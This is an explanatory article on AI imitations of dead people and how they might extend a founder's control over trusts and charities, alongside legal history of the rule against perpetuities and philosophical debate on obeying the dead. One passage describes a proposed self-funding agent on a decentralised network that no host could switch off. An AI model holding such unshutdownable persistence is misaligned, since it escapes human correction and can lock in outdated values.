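# AI that lets past people's preferences keep acting in the world

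## What does it mean for a dead person's preferences to act through AI?

An AI imitation is an AI system trained on a particular person's records, or instructed with them, to answer or act as that person would. CBS News reported in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) that startups now build such systems from dead people's emails, photos and voice recordings, for family and friends to talk to. The same techniques could let a dead person's preferences keep directing advice, money and institutions. People have so far used wills, trusts and founding charters for this. Morris and Brubaker suggested in *Generative Ghosts* (2024) that sectors of the economy relying on such agents could stagnate, because the agents might stay anchored to ideas or values from the past, but they called this whole category of risk particularly speculative.

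Suppose a founder writes in her will, "fund schools in this county". Forty years later, the people in charge of her money must decide whether an online school counts. The will contains nothing about online schools, so they reread it, look at what she funded while she was alive, perhaps ask a court, and then make their own choice in her name. Now suppose she also left an AI imitation of herself. They type in the question and the reply is yes, as long as the pupils live in the county and meet a teacher in person twice a month. The system generated that condition, which the founder never wrote, from her records and from what its underlying model had learned from other people's writing.

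A will is a fixed instruction, so living people decide what to do when circumstances arise that it doesn't cover. An AI imitation can respond to each new question with new sentences under the dead person's name. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) draws a similar line between an online profile, which preserves selected records, and a voice model, which can deliver words that nobody ever recorded. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design for an AI executor, call the ordinary will a "static declaration". They ask their participants instead what an agent may "do, say, spend, and refuse in year forty". A fluent reply from such an agent does not settle the separate question of fidelity, which is whether the person would have given the same answer.

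### Wills, trusts and foundations

In a will, a person directs what should happen to their property after death. In a trust, a settlor puts in property and sets the terms, and a trustee manages the property under those terms for other people, the beneficiaries. *TSEM1004*, a manual page from HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, explains that a trust is a relationship and has no legal personality, so the trustees hold the property in their own names. A settlor can create a trust by will. *Settlor*, an AZ Court Help glossary entry for court users in Arizona, counts a testator (a person who makes a will) as a settlor. A foundation is an organisation, usually a charity, that spends an endowment on the purposes in its founding documents.

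Lawyers call it dead-hand control when a person keeps power over property or institutions after death through binding instructions. The common law has long limited it, notably through the rule against perpetuities. Living people still hold the assets and apply the instructions. An AI imitation of the person who wrote them would be used to work out what the instructions require today.

### The dead and the departed

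Some AI imitations are of living people. A departed person is someone who has left a post or firm while a model of them stays in use there. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, built open-source software for this case, reasoning that a teammate's review standards and local judgment often disappear when the teammate leaves. Unlike a dead person, a departed person can read what the model produces, object to it and correct it, and others can check a doubtful answer with them. This makes their legal and moral position different from that of the dead.

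The two cases do raise some of the same questions. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied Chinese social media posts about AI versions of a dead adviser. In one post, a user imagined a former colleague, reconstructed from messages and documents, who kept writing code and replying to people. The user asked who would answer for the digital employee's mistakes. The obvious candidate is the operator, the living person or organisation that builds, hosts, updates or instructs the imitation, though several operators may share those jobs.

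### How people build an imitation

The easiest method is to give a general-purpose model written instructions along with source documents. The prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) assigns the model the role of a specific survey respondent's "digital twin", supplies logs of that person's answers, and directs the model to treat them as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Zhou and colleagues extend this idea with software that takes in chats, work documents, emails and screenshots and writes two files, one for work judgment (such as an engineer's order of checks when reviewing code) and one for tone and manner. A user's objection that "he would not say that" triggers a correction, and the software keeps old versions so that users can go back. They do not present the result as a faithful model of the person. This method preserves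 only what somebody thought to write down or include. The rest comes from the host model, and the same instructions can give different results on a different one. A user in Shi and DiFranzo's material partly blamed the host model for answers unlike the published demonstrations.

A retrieval system searches an archive and returns passages from it. Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his late father, known as Fredbot, answers relatives' questions only with exact quotations from letters and other papers that the father left. If a similar chatbot of the founder were asked about online schools, it might return a letter in which she praised a village school, and her trustees would still have to decide what it implied about online schools. Many systems combine retrieval with generation, so that a model composes an answer from the retrieved passages. The passages are authentic, but the model supplies the link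 between them and the new question.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a person's text, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Eugenia Kuyda's bot of her dead friend Roman came from a neural network trained on his text messages. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on transcripts marked with the length of pauses and the speed of speech, to capture how a person talks as well as what they talk about. Fine-tuning keeps habits of phrasing and recurring opinions, but in a form that nobody can read, so an heir who suspects an error has no line of text to delete.

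An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, and a memory of what it has done. Hu and Long's design repeats one cycle indefinitely: read the will, interpret its obligations, observe the world, plan, act, and record the result. The tools and the loop let the system act but add no information about the dead person. The memory adds a growing history of events after the death. After forty years, most of what the founder's agent had stored might concern things that happened after she died.

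All of these methods lose some information about the person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of imitations built from survey data, treats any digital twin as lossy by design because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

Whole-brain emulation would not, in principle, have that limit, but it remains hypothetical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. The report classes a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation. Such a model can copy the writer's style and views, but it is likely to fail in situations the diary does not cover. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory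 or report that there was none. According to the report, nobody has yet recorded a whole brain, in any organism, at the level of single neurons and single spikes. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, though its feasibility is still in doubt.

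Lifelike behaviour can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, although a worm's wiring has nothing to do with how flies walk. Their warning was about virtual animals, but it seems to apply to chatbots too, where a convincing manner is weak evidence that the system reasons as the person did.

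### Four routes of influence

However an operator builds it, an imitation can affect the living by speaking in public, by advising, by deciding, or by holding resources.

AI imitations of dead people already commonly speak in public. In early 2024, gun-control activists in the United States appealed to legislators using recreated voices of people killed by guns. The same year, a Polish radio station broadcast an interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died more than a decade earlier, without telling listeners that it was simulated. The founder's imitation might likewise give interviews opposing online schools. Nobody would have to obey it, and its influence would depend on how much weight audiences gave her name.

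An AI imitation of a dead person gives advice when someone consults it about a particular choice. Zhang Xuefeng, who helped Chinese families choose universities and degree courses, died on 24 March 2026, and independent developers soon released instruction packages that imitate him. Shi and DiFranzo describe one family's account of using such a package. An older sibling bought nearly 600 scanned pages of admissions plans and past records, had a coding agent extract the figures, and used the Zhang package to frame the priorities. The sibling found errors in the data and left the final choice to the student. The advice could therefore affect the outcome only through a living person's decision. It is unclear how strong a check that is, because people often turn to an expert when they cannot judge the answer themselves.

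An imitation makes a decision when its output takes effect without anyone's approval. If the terms of the founder's trust made the reply on online schools binding, her trustees could not overrule it. Morris and Brubaker suggest that such a system might one day arbitrate disputes over the meaning of a will, and they list its role in managing trusts among the questions that planning tools would have to address. They do not report that either has happened. Under such an arrangement, the executor would lose the power to refuse. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused. Hu and Long remark that a faithful agent would have burned them.

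Giving an AI agent its own resources is the route that needs the least continuing help from the living. In Hu and Long's design, the money passes to the agent rather than to an heir. The agent pays for its own computing, spends no more than its endowment earns, and accepts gifts from anyone. One participant, from a family that practises ancestor veneration, liked the idea of grandchildren sending cryptocurrency to an ancestor who could spend it. The platform only drafts and simulates such wills, and has not built an agent for anyone who has died. Some parts of the design already exist, since software agents with their own digital wallets can buy computing time.

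### The design of a generative ghost

*Generative ghost* is Morris and Brubaker's term for an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new content or act. Fredbot falls outside their definition because it only quotes. They sort the possible designs along seven dimensions. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) lists other terms, including deadbot, griefbot and postmortem avatar.

| Dimension | The choice |
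|---|---|
| Provenance | The represented person made the system, or other people did |
| Deployment timeline | It was in use before the death, or it started afterwards |
| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the person, or about the person |
| Multiplicity | One ghost, or several for different audiences or from different makers |
| Cutoff date | It stays as it was at the death, or it keeps changing |
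| Embodiment | It has a robot body or a rich avatar, or it is a plain chatbot |
| Representee type | It stands for a human, or for an animal such as a pet |

Some of these choices matter more to mourners than to institutions. Embodiment has made little practical difference so far, since most current systems run on a screen or as a voice, according to *Generative Horcrux* (2026). Limiting anthropomorphism may be a weak safeguard, even though a system that only speaks about the founder involves a smaller claim than one that speaks as her. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people chat with both kinds of system, using GPT-4 and short descriptions the participants supplied. Several began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt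 right than whether it was accurate. The study was small, and each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, so it cannot show how a board of trustees would behave.

The authority of a system's output depends partly on who built it. If the founder built the system herself, tested its replies and approved it for this use, her trustees have some reason to treat its output as an extension of her instructions. If her children or her former company built it after her death, the output is their interpretation of her, however closely it copies her voice. Morris and Brubaker further divide third-party ghosts into those the person authorised, for instance in a will, and those nobody authorised. Independent developers made the Zhang packages from his public books, interviews and speeches, and according to one post about them, he had died sixteen days earlier. Some cases are harder to place. A person might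 set up an assistant to answer routine email and die without considering whether it should keep running. That system is first-party, but its maker never agreed to its use after their death.

A ghost's cutoff date determines whose values it reflects over time. A static ghost keeps the outlook its maker gave it, but its knowledge becomes outdated. One commenter expected the Zhang persona to be obsolete within "one or two years", since admissions rules and job markets change. The maker of one fine-tuned version proposed to update it by collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style, and continuing to train on the result. This might well improve the advice, but families would then receive living people's judgments under a dead man's name. The founder's trustees may likewise be bound by her decades-old views on schools if her ghost is static, or by its operator's current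 views if it evolves.

The two labels also oversimplify the choice, because parts of a ghost can change separately. Morris and Brubaker distinguish the ghost's character from the information that reaches it. A ghost could learn of a wedding or an election without acquiring new interests. Hu and Long fix the signed will at death, let the agent's memory grow, and allow newer models to replace the one that interprets both. The founder's words would then stay the same for a century while the model interpreting them changed many times. Hu and Long list the resulting drift as an open problem.

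They also add a consideration outside the seven dimensions, which they call infrastructural persistence, meaning whether anyone can switch the ghost off. Today's ghosts are commercial products, and they disappear when a company closes or a bill goes unpaid. An agent that paid its own running costs on a decentralised network would have no single host that could shut it down. Under Hu and Long's scheme, it would stop only through a procedure the dead person had accepted in advance, such as a vote of descendants or a court's attestation. Persistence is therefore the design choice that bears most directly on value lock-in, a sharp and lasting fall in the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold.

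## How has the law limited the control of the dead?

In medieval England, the church was the first owner that could keep land for ever. When an ordinary landholder died, his lord collected a payment from the heir, took charge of the land if the heir was a child, and got it back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave it land lost this income for good. Lawyers called the problem mortmain, from the Law French for "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned such gifts, though kings still sold permission for them.

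Landowning families wanted similar permanence for their descendants. Parliament made it possible in 1285 with a form of ownership called the fee tail, whose history Cronan (2023) traces in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*. An owner granted land to someone and "the heirs of his body". That person held it for life, and it then passed to the eldest child in each generation until the line died out. A holder could sell the use of the land only for his own lifetime. Lenders who accepted the land as security could lose it when the borrower died, and holders had little reason to pay for improvements. By the fifteenth century, families held much of the land in England on these terms.

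Judges let holders of entailed land, which had to pass to their descendants, sell it by means of a staged lawsuit called the common recovery, which first appears in a reported case in 1472. A friend sued the holder, claiming a better right to the land. The holder called on a third man to defend the title, and the third man lost. The court gave the friend full ownership and ordered the third man to compensate the holder's descendants with land of equal value, which he did not have. The friend then transferred the land back to the holder, who could now sell it.

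Landowners' lawyers responded with the strict settlement. When an eldest son married, he exchanged his future fee tail for an interest that lasted only for his life, and the fee tail went to his unborn children. No adult in possession held the fee tail, so a friendly plaintiff had nobody to sue. The scheme's weakness was that living heirs had to agree to renew it in each generation, though Cronan notes that family expectations usually kept it going.

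The Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682) concerned a different device, a gift that would shift from one person to another if some future event occurred. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son was mentally incapacitated, and the earl expected the family title to pass to his second son, Henry. He put an estate in trust for Henry, but it would go to a younger son, Charles, if the eldest died childless in Henry's lifetime. When that happened, Henry refused to give up the estate and argued that the shifting gift was a perpetuity. Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, found for Charles because the question of who would get the estate was bound to be settled within one lifetime. He declined to set an outer limit, suggesting only that there would be one "when any inconvenience appears" (Waggoner, 2014, *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*). Later judges took about 150 years to settle on a definite limit.

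### The rule against perpetuities

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, summarized the resulting rule in the late nineteenth century, writing that "no interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ..." when the interest begins.

An interest vests when we know who will take the property and no condition remains except the end of someone else's earlier interest in it. The words "if at all" matter because a gift may validly fail. The rule requires certainty, on the first day, that the gift will either vest or fail by the deadline. A life in being is a person alive on that day, which for a will is the day the testator dies. Lawyers can pick almost anyone, including people who receive nothing, so a careful drafter names a group of babies to get a long period. Viehman (2021) estimates in *Texas's New Rule Against Perpetuities* that the longest possible trust under the old Texas version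 of the rule lasted roughly 110 years.

The 21 years come from the age at which children became adults. According to Krier and Dukeminier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003), English judges accepted that a father might have good reason to keep land from an incompetent son, since he knew the son, but he could know nothing about people not yet born. The judges therefore let his decisions bind the land for the lifetimes of people he could have known, and later added time for the next generation to grow up. On this view, the law should enforce a dead person's instructions for about as long as they are based on knowledge of the people they affect.

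A simple gift shows how the rule against perpetuities works. If a testator leaves money "to A for life, then to A's first child to reach 21", and A is alive but has no adult children, A is the life in being. All of A's children will be born or conceived by the time A dies, so any child who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of A's death, plus the extra time the law allows for a pregnancy. The gift is valid because it cannot vest too late.

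If the required age is 25 instead of 21, the gift to the child is void from the start, because a child under four when A dies would need more than 21 years to reach 25. A might have another child after the testator's death, all the older children might die, and A might then die when the new child is one. That child would turn 25 about 24 years after A's death, three years past the deadline. The gift is void even if A already has a healthy daughter of 24 who will almost certainly qualify next year. A still gets the money for life, but afterwards it goes back to the testator's estate.

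Judges applied this logic even to events that were almost impossible. Krier and Dukeminier describe the "fertile octogenarian" case, in which the law conclusively presumes that a person of any age can have another child. In their example, A is 70, and the possibility of another child voids a gift to A's grandchildren. In the "unborn widow" case, a gift fails because a married man might leave a widow who was not yet born when the testator died.

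Reformers wanted courts to wait and see what actually happened, an approach Pennsylvania adopted in 1947. A uniform law of 1986, which over half the states enacted at some point, gave doubtful gifts a flat 90 years to vest, and the United Kingdom chose 125 years for England and Wales in 2009. Lewis Simes, a Michigan law professor, had warned in 1953 that waiting would favour the dead hand and that the old rule would eventually disappear. Fifty years later, Krier and Dukeminier thought he had been right about that.

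The rule also had a gap that no reform of this kind could close. It governs when interests vest but does not directly limit how long a trust can last. If every beneficiary's share has vested in time, the trustee may go on managing the money under the settlor's terms after the deadline for vesting.

### Saving up the income

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, kept most of his fortune from his family for decades without breaking the rule against perpetuities. His will left about £600,000 in trust and directed the trustees to reinvest the income until all his sons and grandsons living at his death had died. They would then divide the total among certain male descendants. The courts upheld the will because the rule allowed a delay measured by the lifetimes of people already alive. Contemporaries feared that the fund would grow large enough to rival the state's finances, and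 in 1800 Parliament passed an act that restricted such accumulation, typically to 21 years after the death.

Compound growth explains the alarm. If $1 million grows at 3% a year above inflation and the trustees pay nothing out, the fund will be worth about $369 million in today's money after 200 years. Annual fees of one percentage point would reduce that to about $52 million.

Thellusson's own trust did much worse. It was worth only slightly more when it ended, 63 years later, than when it began, according to Adam Hirsch's 2025 review of the legal historian Lawrence Friedman's work in the online journal Jotwell. Instructions to accumulate income encourage lawsuits, which use up capital even when they fail, and any trust can lose money on bad investments. One trust doesn't show what usually happens, and a modern trustee with index funds might do better. Parliament has since become less worried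 about accumulation, and in 2009 it removed the limit for new private trusts in England and Wales but kept one, normally of 21 years, for charities.

### Changing a dead person's terms

The law has long allowed charities to last for ever, so the founder in the earlier example, who left money for schools in her county, would not have had to consider lives in being. Her trustees would still be subject to cy pres (Law French for "as near as possible"), a court's power to redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails.

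Judges traditionally use cy pres to change a charitable gift only if its purpose has become impossible or impractical and the settlor had a general charitable intent, meaning that she would rather see the gift change than see it fail and go to her heirs. Hirsch observes that courts find this intent even where it is improbable, for instance to end racial discrimination that a bigoted donor had demanded. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for the states, courts presume general charitable intent, and anyone who wants to disprove it can do so only in the first 21 years.

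The Buck Trust shows how strict the first requirement can be. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left shares in an oil company to help the needy, and for other charitable purposes, in Marin County, California, which was already one of the richest counties in the country. Shell then bought the company, and a bequest of roughly $10 million became worth more than $250 million. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a sum and that the money would do more good elsewhere. The court refused in 1986. It found that her purpose had not failed, because Marin still had charitable needs, and that a better use for the money was not enough reason to override her. The foundation gave up its role, and a new foundation in Marin took over.

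If courts followed that approach, the founder's trustees would have to keep spending in her county even if it grew rich and lost most of its children, as long as some suitable school remained. Hirsch concludes that charities in the long run stop following their founders' visions, though they keep the founders' names. The Buck decision suggests that this change can be slow where the terms are clear and the money can still be spent.

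Under a related doctrine for private trusts, a court may let trustees depart from a term when circumstances the trust's creator did not foresee would otherwise defeat the trust's purpose. The will of Joseph Pulitzer, the newspaper publisher who died in 1911, forbade his trustees under any circumstances to sell their shares in the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the paper was failing, and a New York court allowed the sale. It reasoned that Pulitzer's main aim had been to provide for his family and that he could not have meant the paper's failure to ruin them. The court put its judgment of what he would have wanted above his written words. Cronan cites the legal scholar John Langbein, who asked whether firmer drafting could have made the ban binding even in those circumstances.

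Originally this doctrine applied only to administrative terms, such as which investments to hold. Most states now also apply it to terms that decide who gets what. Beneficiaries can sometimes end a trust even if nothing unforeseen has happened. In England, adult beneficiaries who all agree have been able to do so since 1841. American courts followed an 1889 Massachusetts case under which beneficiaries cannot end a trust if that would defeat a material purpose of the settlor, which gives the dead person something close to a veto. Many states now also allow decanting, in which a trustee with discretion over payments moves the assets into a new trust with different terms, without going to court.

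### The rise of perpetual trusts

A perpetual trust is a private trust with no required end date, and for most of the twentieth century few people wanted one. Wisconsin, Idaho and South Dakota permitted them before 1986. *Trust the Process* (Kraning, 2025) recounts how South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983 with a thirteen-word statute. The state had just attracted Citibank's credit card business by removing its cap on interest rates and was looking for more financial work.

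Waggoner blames Congress for leading states to drop the rule against perpetuities, which limited how long a trust could last. Wealthy families had avoided estate tax by giving each generation only the income from a trust, so that nothing taxable changed hands at a death. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on transfers that skip a generation, now at 40%, but exempted the first $1 million that each settlor put in. A trust that began within the exemption stayed exempt however large it grew. Congress set no time limit because it assumed that state law would end such trusts. Any state that dropped the rule could therefore offer families a permanent tax exemption, and bankers and estate lawyers lobbied their legislatures to do so to keep the business from moving to other states.

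The tax makes a large difference over long periods. If the family had paid 40% of the fund in tax every 25 years, the $1 million that grew to $369 million in 200 years would have grown to only about $6 million. The exemption has also risen. A married couple can put $30 million into such a trust in 2026, according to *The Rockefellers Will Pay No Estate Tax Again This Generation* (Rios, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that tax was the main attraction of perpetual trusts. Waggoner cites a study by Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach, who used trustees' reports to federal regulators to estimate that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved into states allowing such trusts. States that taxed the income of trusts from other states gained no observable business from abolishing the rule against perpetuities. If settlors had mainly wanted to govern their descendants, those states would probably have gained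 some business too.

Public indifference also helped weaken the rule against perpetuities. In *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, an essay he says rests on observation and intuition, Dobris (2000) points out that the old objection concerned land that nobody could sell. A modern trustee usually holds shares and can sell them at any time. Most people who create trusts in Alaska live elsewhere, so Alaskans have little reason to mind.

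In 2014, Waggoner listed nineteen states, along with the District of Columbia, that allowed trusts to last forever, and eight more that allowed terms of between 360 and 1,000 years. In 2023, Cronan counted twelve states with no rule against perpetuities and five with the traditional rule; the rest had modified it. The totals differ partly because a state can keep the rule while exempting trusts from it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 654* gives interests in trusts created from September 2021 up to 300 years to vest, nearly three times the old maximum. In February 2025, West Virginia delegates introduced *House Bill 2711*, which would allow 1,000 years.

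South Dakota has probably gained the most. *South Dakota Turned Itself Into A Tax Haven* (Gleckman, 2021) put the trust assets managed there at more than $367 billion at the end of 2020. By the end of 2024, the state's trust companies held $814 billion, nearly five times the total ten years earlier, according to state data published by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted in *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts* (Dakota Free Press, 2025). *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (South Dakota Division of Banking, 2026) shows 114 trust companies, slightly below the peak of 118. The asset totals cover every kind of trust, and settlors also choose the state for its privacy rules and lack of income tax, so $814 billion is not a measure of the wealth under perpetual control.

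Perpetual trusts may be unconstitutional in several states. In *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014) found bans on "perpetuities" in the constitutions of nine states, namely Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. Five of them (Arizona, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee and Wyoming) already had statutes permitting perpetual or very long trusts, and Texas has since passed one. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue that the bans were meant to prohibit the fee tail and anything that worked like it, including perpetual trusts. They conclude that courts in those states should refuse to recognise perpetual trusts, possibly including those set up in other states.

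The argument has not stopped legislatures or always persuaded judges. Haws and Viehman's 2021 slides, *Looking Far (And Not So Far) Ahead*, explain Texas's new 300-year term and also list the Texas ban among the sources of the state's old rule. A North Carolina appeals court upheld that state's statute in 2010, reading the constitution as a ban on property that nobody can sell. Under that reading, it is enough that a trustee has the power to sell the property, whereas Horowitz and Sitkoff look at whether one family keeps the wealth.

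The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, voted unanimously in 2010 to call the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". It proposed that the control of the person who creates a trust should extend to no more than two younger generations, which for most families means until the last grandchild dies.

Waggoner, who drafted the institute's text, gives the reasons. If each couple has two children and generations are 25 years apart, a trust has about 450 living beneficiaries after 150 years and about 114,500 after 350. By then they're no more closely related to the settlor than strangers are. Each of them can sue the trustee. The trust document also becomes outdated. Nobody drafting a trust in 1650 could have provided for adopted children or surrogate births, and today's drafters can't foresee what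 will count as a family in 2400.

His projections ignore marriages between distant cousins, which would lower the number of beneficiaries. Many trusts also let a beneficiary direct a share out of the trust to the next generation, though that money then loses its tax exemption. After 200 years there would be 1,792 beneficiaries, so even the $369 million fund comes to about $206,000 each. This somewhat eases the fear of dynasties, because no heir would be especially rich, but one trustee would still control the whole sum under terms written two centuries earlier.

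It is less clear how much those terms would still bind the trustee. Hirsch links the end of the rule to the looser law on changing trusts, because the living would not tolerate private trusts that were both perpetual and unalterable. Under the newer law, the dead can keep control long past the old rule's time limit, but that control depends more on how trustees and judges interpret the settlor's purposes.

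### What the rule never covered

Even at its strictest, the rule against perpetuities applied to a fairly narrow kind of control. It did not limit how long charitable trusts could last. Waggoner gives two reasons for tolerating these trusts: a charity must benefit the public, and courts can use cy pres to modify its purpose when that purpose becomes outdated. Texas kept the exemption when it rewrote its rule in 2021.

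Companies also escape the rule against perpetuities. A company can exist indefinitely and own property in its own name, so its work can continue without any gift having to vest in a new generation. A founder who wants lasting influence can write her aims into the company's charter, although shareholders can usually amend it and managers can sell the business. Dobris recalls that Americans once distrusted business corporations enough to require special legislation for many of them, and that hardly anyone now objects to their having no end date. He notes that the public also accepts other long-lived funds, such as college endowments and pension trusts. He also imagines an "ultimate" perpetuity, a perpetual trust that holds the shares of a perpetual corporation.

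The rule against perpetuities has never applied to advice. Many settlors leave their trustees a letter of wishes, which the trustees may consider but need not follow. Nobody's right to the property depends on the letter, so it creates no property interest that a court could declare void, and the rule sets no date after which the trustees must stop reading it. The same would be true of an AI imitation of the settlor that only answered trustees' questions. A trust that made the AI's answers binding would be a harder case.

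## Should the wishes of the dead bind the living?

Courts and legislatures have mostly argued about how long a dead person's instructions should last. Whether the living have any duty to obey the dead is a question for philosophers, and the best-known texts on it come from a debate over the French Revolution.

After James II lost his throne in 1688, Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Edmund Burke, a British politician who opposed the French Revolution, held that the English had thereby given up any right to choose their own rulers. *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, a set of extracts from his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), contrasts the state with a partnership in the pepper trade, which the partners may dissolve when they like. Burke argues that the state pursues science, art and virtue, and that because no single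 generation can finish that work, the partnership must include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He also argues that each person's own stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages".

This is a good reason to be cautious about changing customs that many people have tried out over centuries. It gives much less support to a single founder's plan for schools, which relies on one person's reasoning and which nobody has tested.

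In *The Rights of Man* (1791), Paine replied that the Parliament of 1688 could bind itself and the people it represented, but nobody born later. He called "governing beyond the grave" the "most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". In his view, old laws stay in force only because the living could repeal them and choose not to, which amounts to consent. On this reasoning, a law that forbids its own repeal has no authority over later generations because it rules out that consent.

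### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson tries to calculate when a generation's authority runs out. He starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it yields without owning it outright. He argues that when a man dies, his land returns to society, which may pass it to his children, his creditors or whoever his will names. They receive it under the law of their society, not through any natural right of the dead man to give it to them.

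Jefferson then imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one, because any longer debt would fall on people who never agreed to it. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed the ages at 23,994 deaths. If that many people were born every year and died at those ages, the population would stay at 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and eight months. Jefferson reasoned that a majority can bind a society only until most of the adults alive at the time of the decision have died. He rounded that period to 19 years and applied the limit to public debts, constitutions and all other laws. He thought the same principle allowed a legislature to redirect land that people had long ago given in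 perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. In a stable society where everyone died at 81, half the adults would be dead after 30 years. Even Jefferson's version leaves some people out, since anyone who turned 21 the day after a vote would have to live with the result for 19 years.

He also considered the objection that laws need not expire if people can repeal them. He thought repeal was a poor substitute for expiry because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. A bad law can therefore survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

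Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), was sceptical. He wrote that the living may have a natural title to the earth, but only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements have an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. A debt that pays for resisting an invasion also benefits the unborn, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. But Madison thought the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced. He also feared that if every law lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and violent struggles would follow. He relied instead on tacit assent, much as Paine did.

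### Mill's compromise

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill accepts that ownership includes the power to leave property by will, but denies that the founder of a school should be able to dictate for ever what it teaches. Nobody can know which doctrines will be fit to teach centuries after their death. An endowment at Warboys in Huntingdonshire, for example, kept paying for a yearly sermon against witchcraft after people had stopped believing in it.

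By 1869 Mill thought the reformers were winning too completely. One of them, Fitch, wanted to ban gifts of money for public purposes unless they went through a publicly controlled body. In an essay on endowments that year, reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, Mill objected that such a body would fund only what the majority already liked. His example was a man who had left money for a hospital for sick animals. The newspapers jeered, although it would have been the first in Europe and might have taught doctors a good deal about disease. Mill wanted the law to protect a founder's purpose for a fixed term, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, so that unpopular ideas got a fair trial. During that time the state could step in to prevent a clear public harm, but not merely because it had found a better use for the money. Afterwards it could change the purpose entirely.

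Under that scheme, the California court was right in 1986 to keep Beryl Buck's oil fortune in wealthy Marin County, because she had died only eleven years earlier. The state would gain the power to rewrite her terms at some point between 2025 and 2075.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

Mill and Jefferson asked what arrangement suits society, but some later philosophers have argued that ignoring a dead person's wishes wrongs that person. In *Harm to Others*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that people can suffer harm without learning of it, for instance when a slander about them spreads in a distant town. He reasoned that if ignorance doesn't prevent harm, death need not either. In his view, someone who ruins a dead woman's reputation or wrecks her life's work still sets back her interests.

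In "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), George Pitcher argued that events after a person's death can harm her as she was when alive. If the world blew up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, that would make it true, even while Reagan was in office, that he was the second-to-last president. Nothing would have travelled back in time. Similarly, if the founder's schools collapse after her death, that makes it true that she spent her life on something that was going to fail.

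In "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), Ernest Partridge had already rejected an earlier version of Feinberg's view. He argued that an interest requires someone to whom things matter, and that no such person exists after death. He still thought people should honour wills, because the living care about what will happen after they die and can rely on others to honour their wills only if everyone keeps the practice going. On this account, the living owe the duty to one another and could presumably change the practice if it stopped serving them.

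Promises to the dying seem to many people the clearest case of a duty to the dead. But they don't justify unlimited obedience, since serious enough harm or hardship can outweigh any promise. Unlike the living, the dead also can't release someone from a promise that has become pointless.

Many societies treat dead relatives as continuing members of the family. In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti described the "living-dead", ancestors to whom families offer food and drink as long as someone who knew them is alive, which may be four or five generations. The *Analects* of Confucius calls a son filial if he keeps to his father's ways for three years after the father's death. These traditions give the dead more standing than most European philosophers do, but both examples set a time limit. The limit Mbiti describes resembles the rule against perpetuities,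 which also measures the power of the dead by the lifetimes of people alive when they died.

### Lam's case against

In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019), Barry Lam, a philosopher at Vassar College, makes one of the most thorough recent arguments against obeying the dead. He imagines a law that lets people write a "perpetual vote" into their wills, to count in every future election. He expects nearly everyone to reject it, because the dead neither benefit nor suffer from what a government does, they cannot learn about changes in the world, and their votes would dilute those of the living. He adds that existing law doesn't let a business owner bind her company after death, for example by forbidding it ever to trade with Japan.

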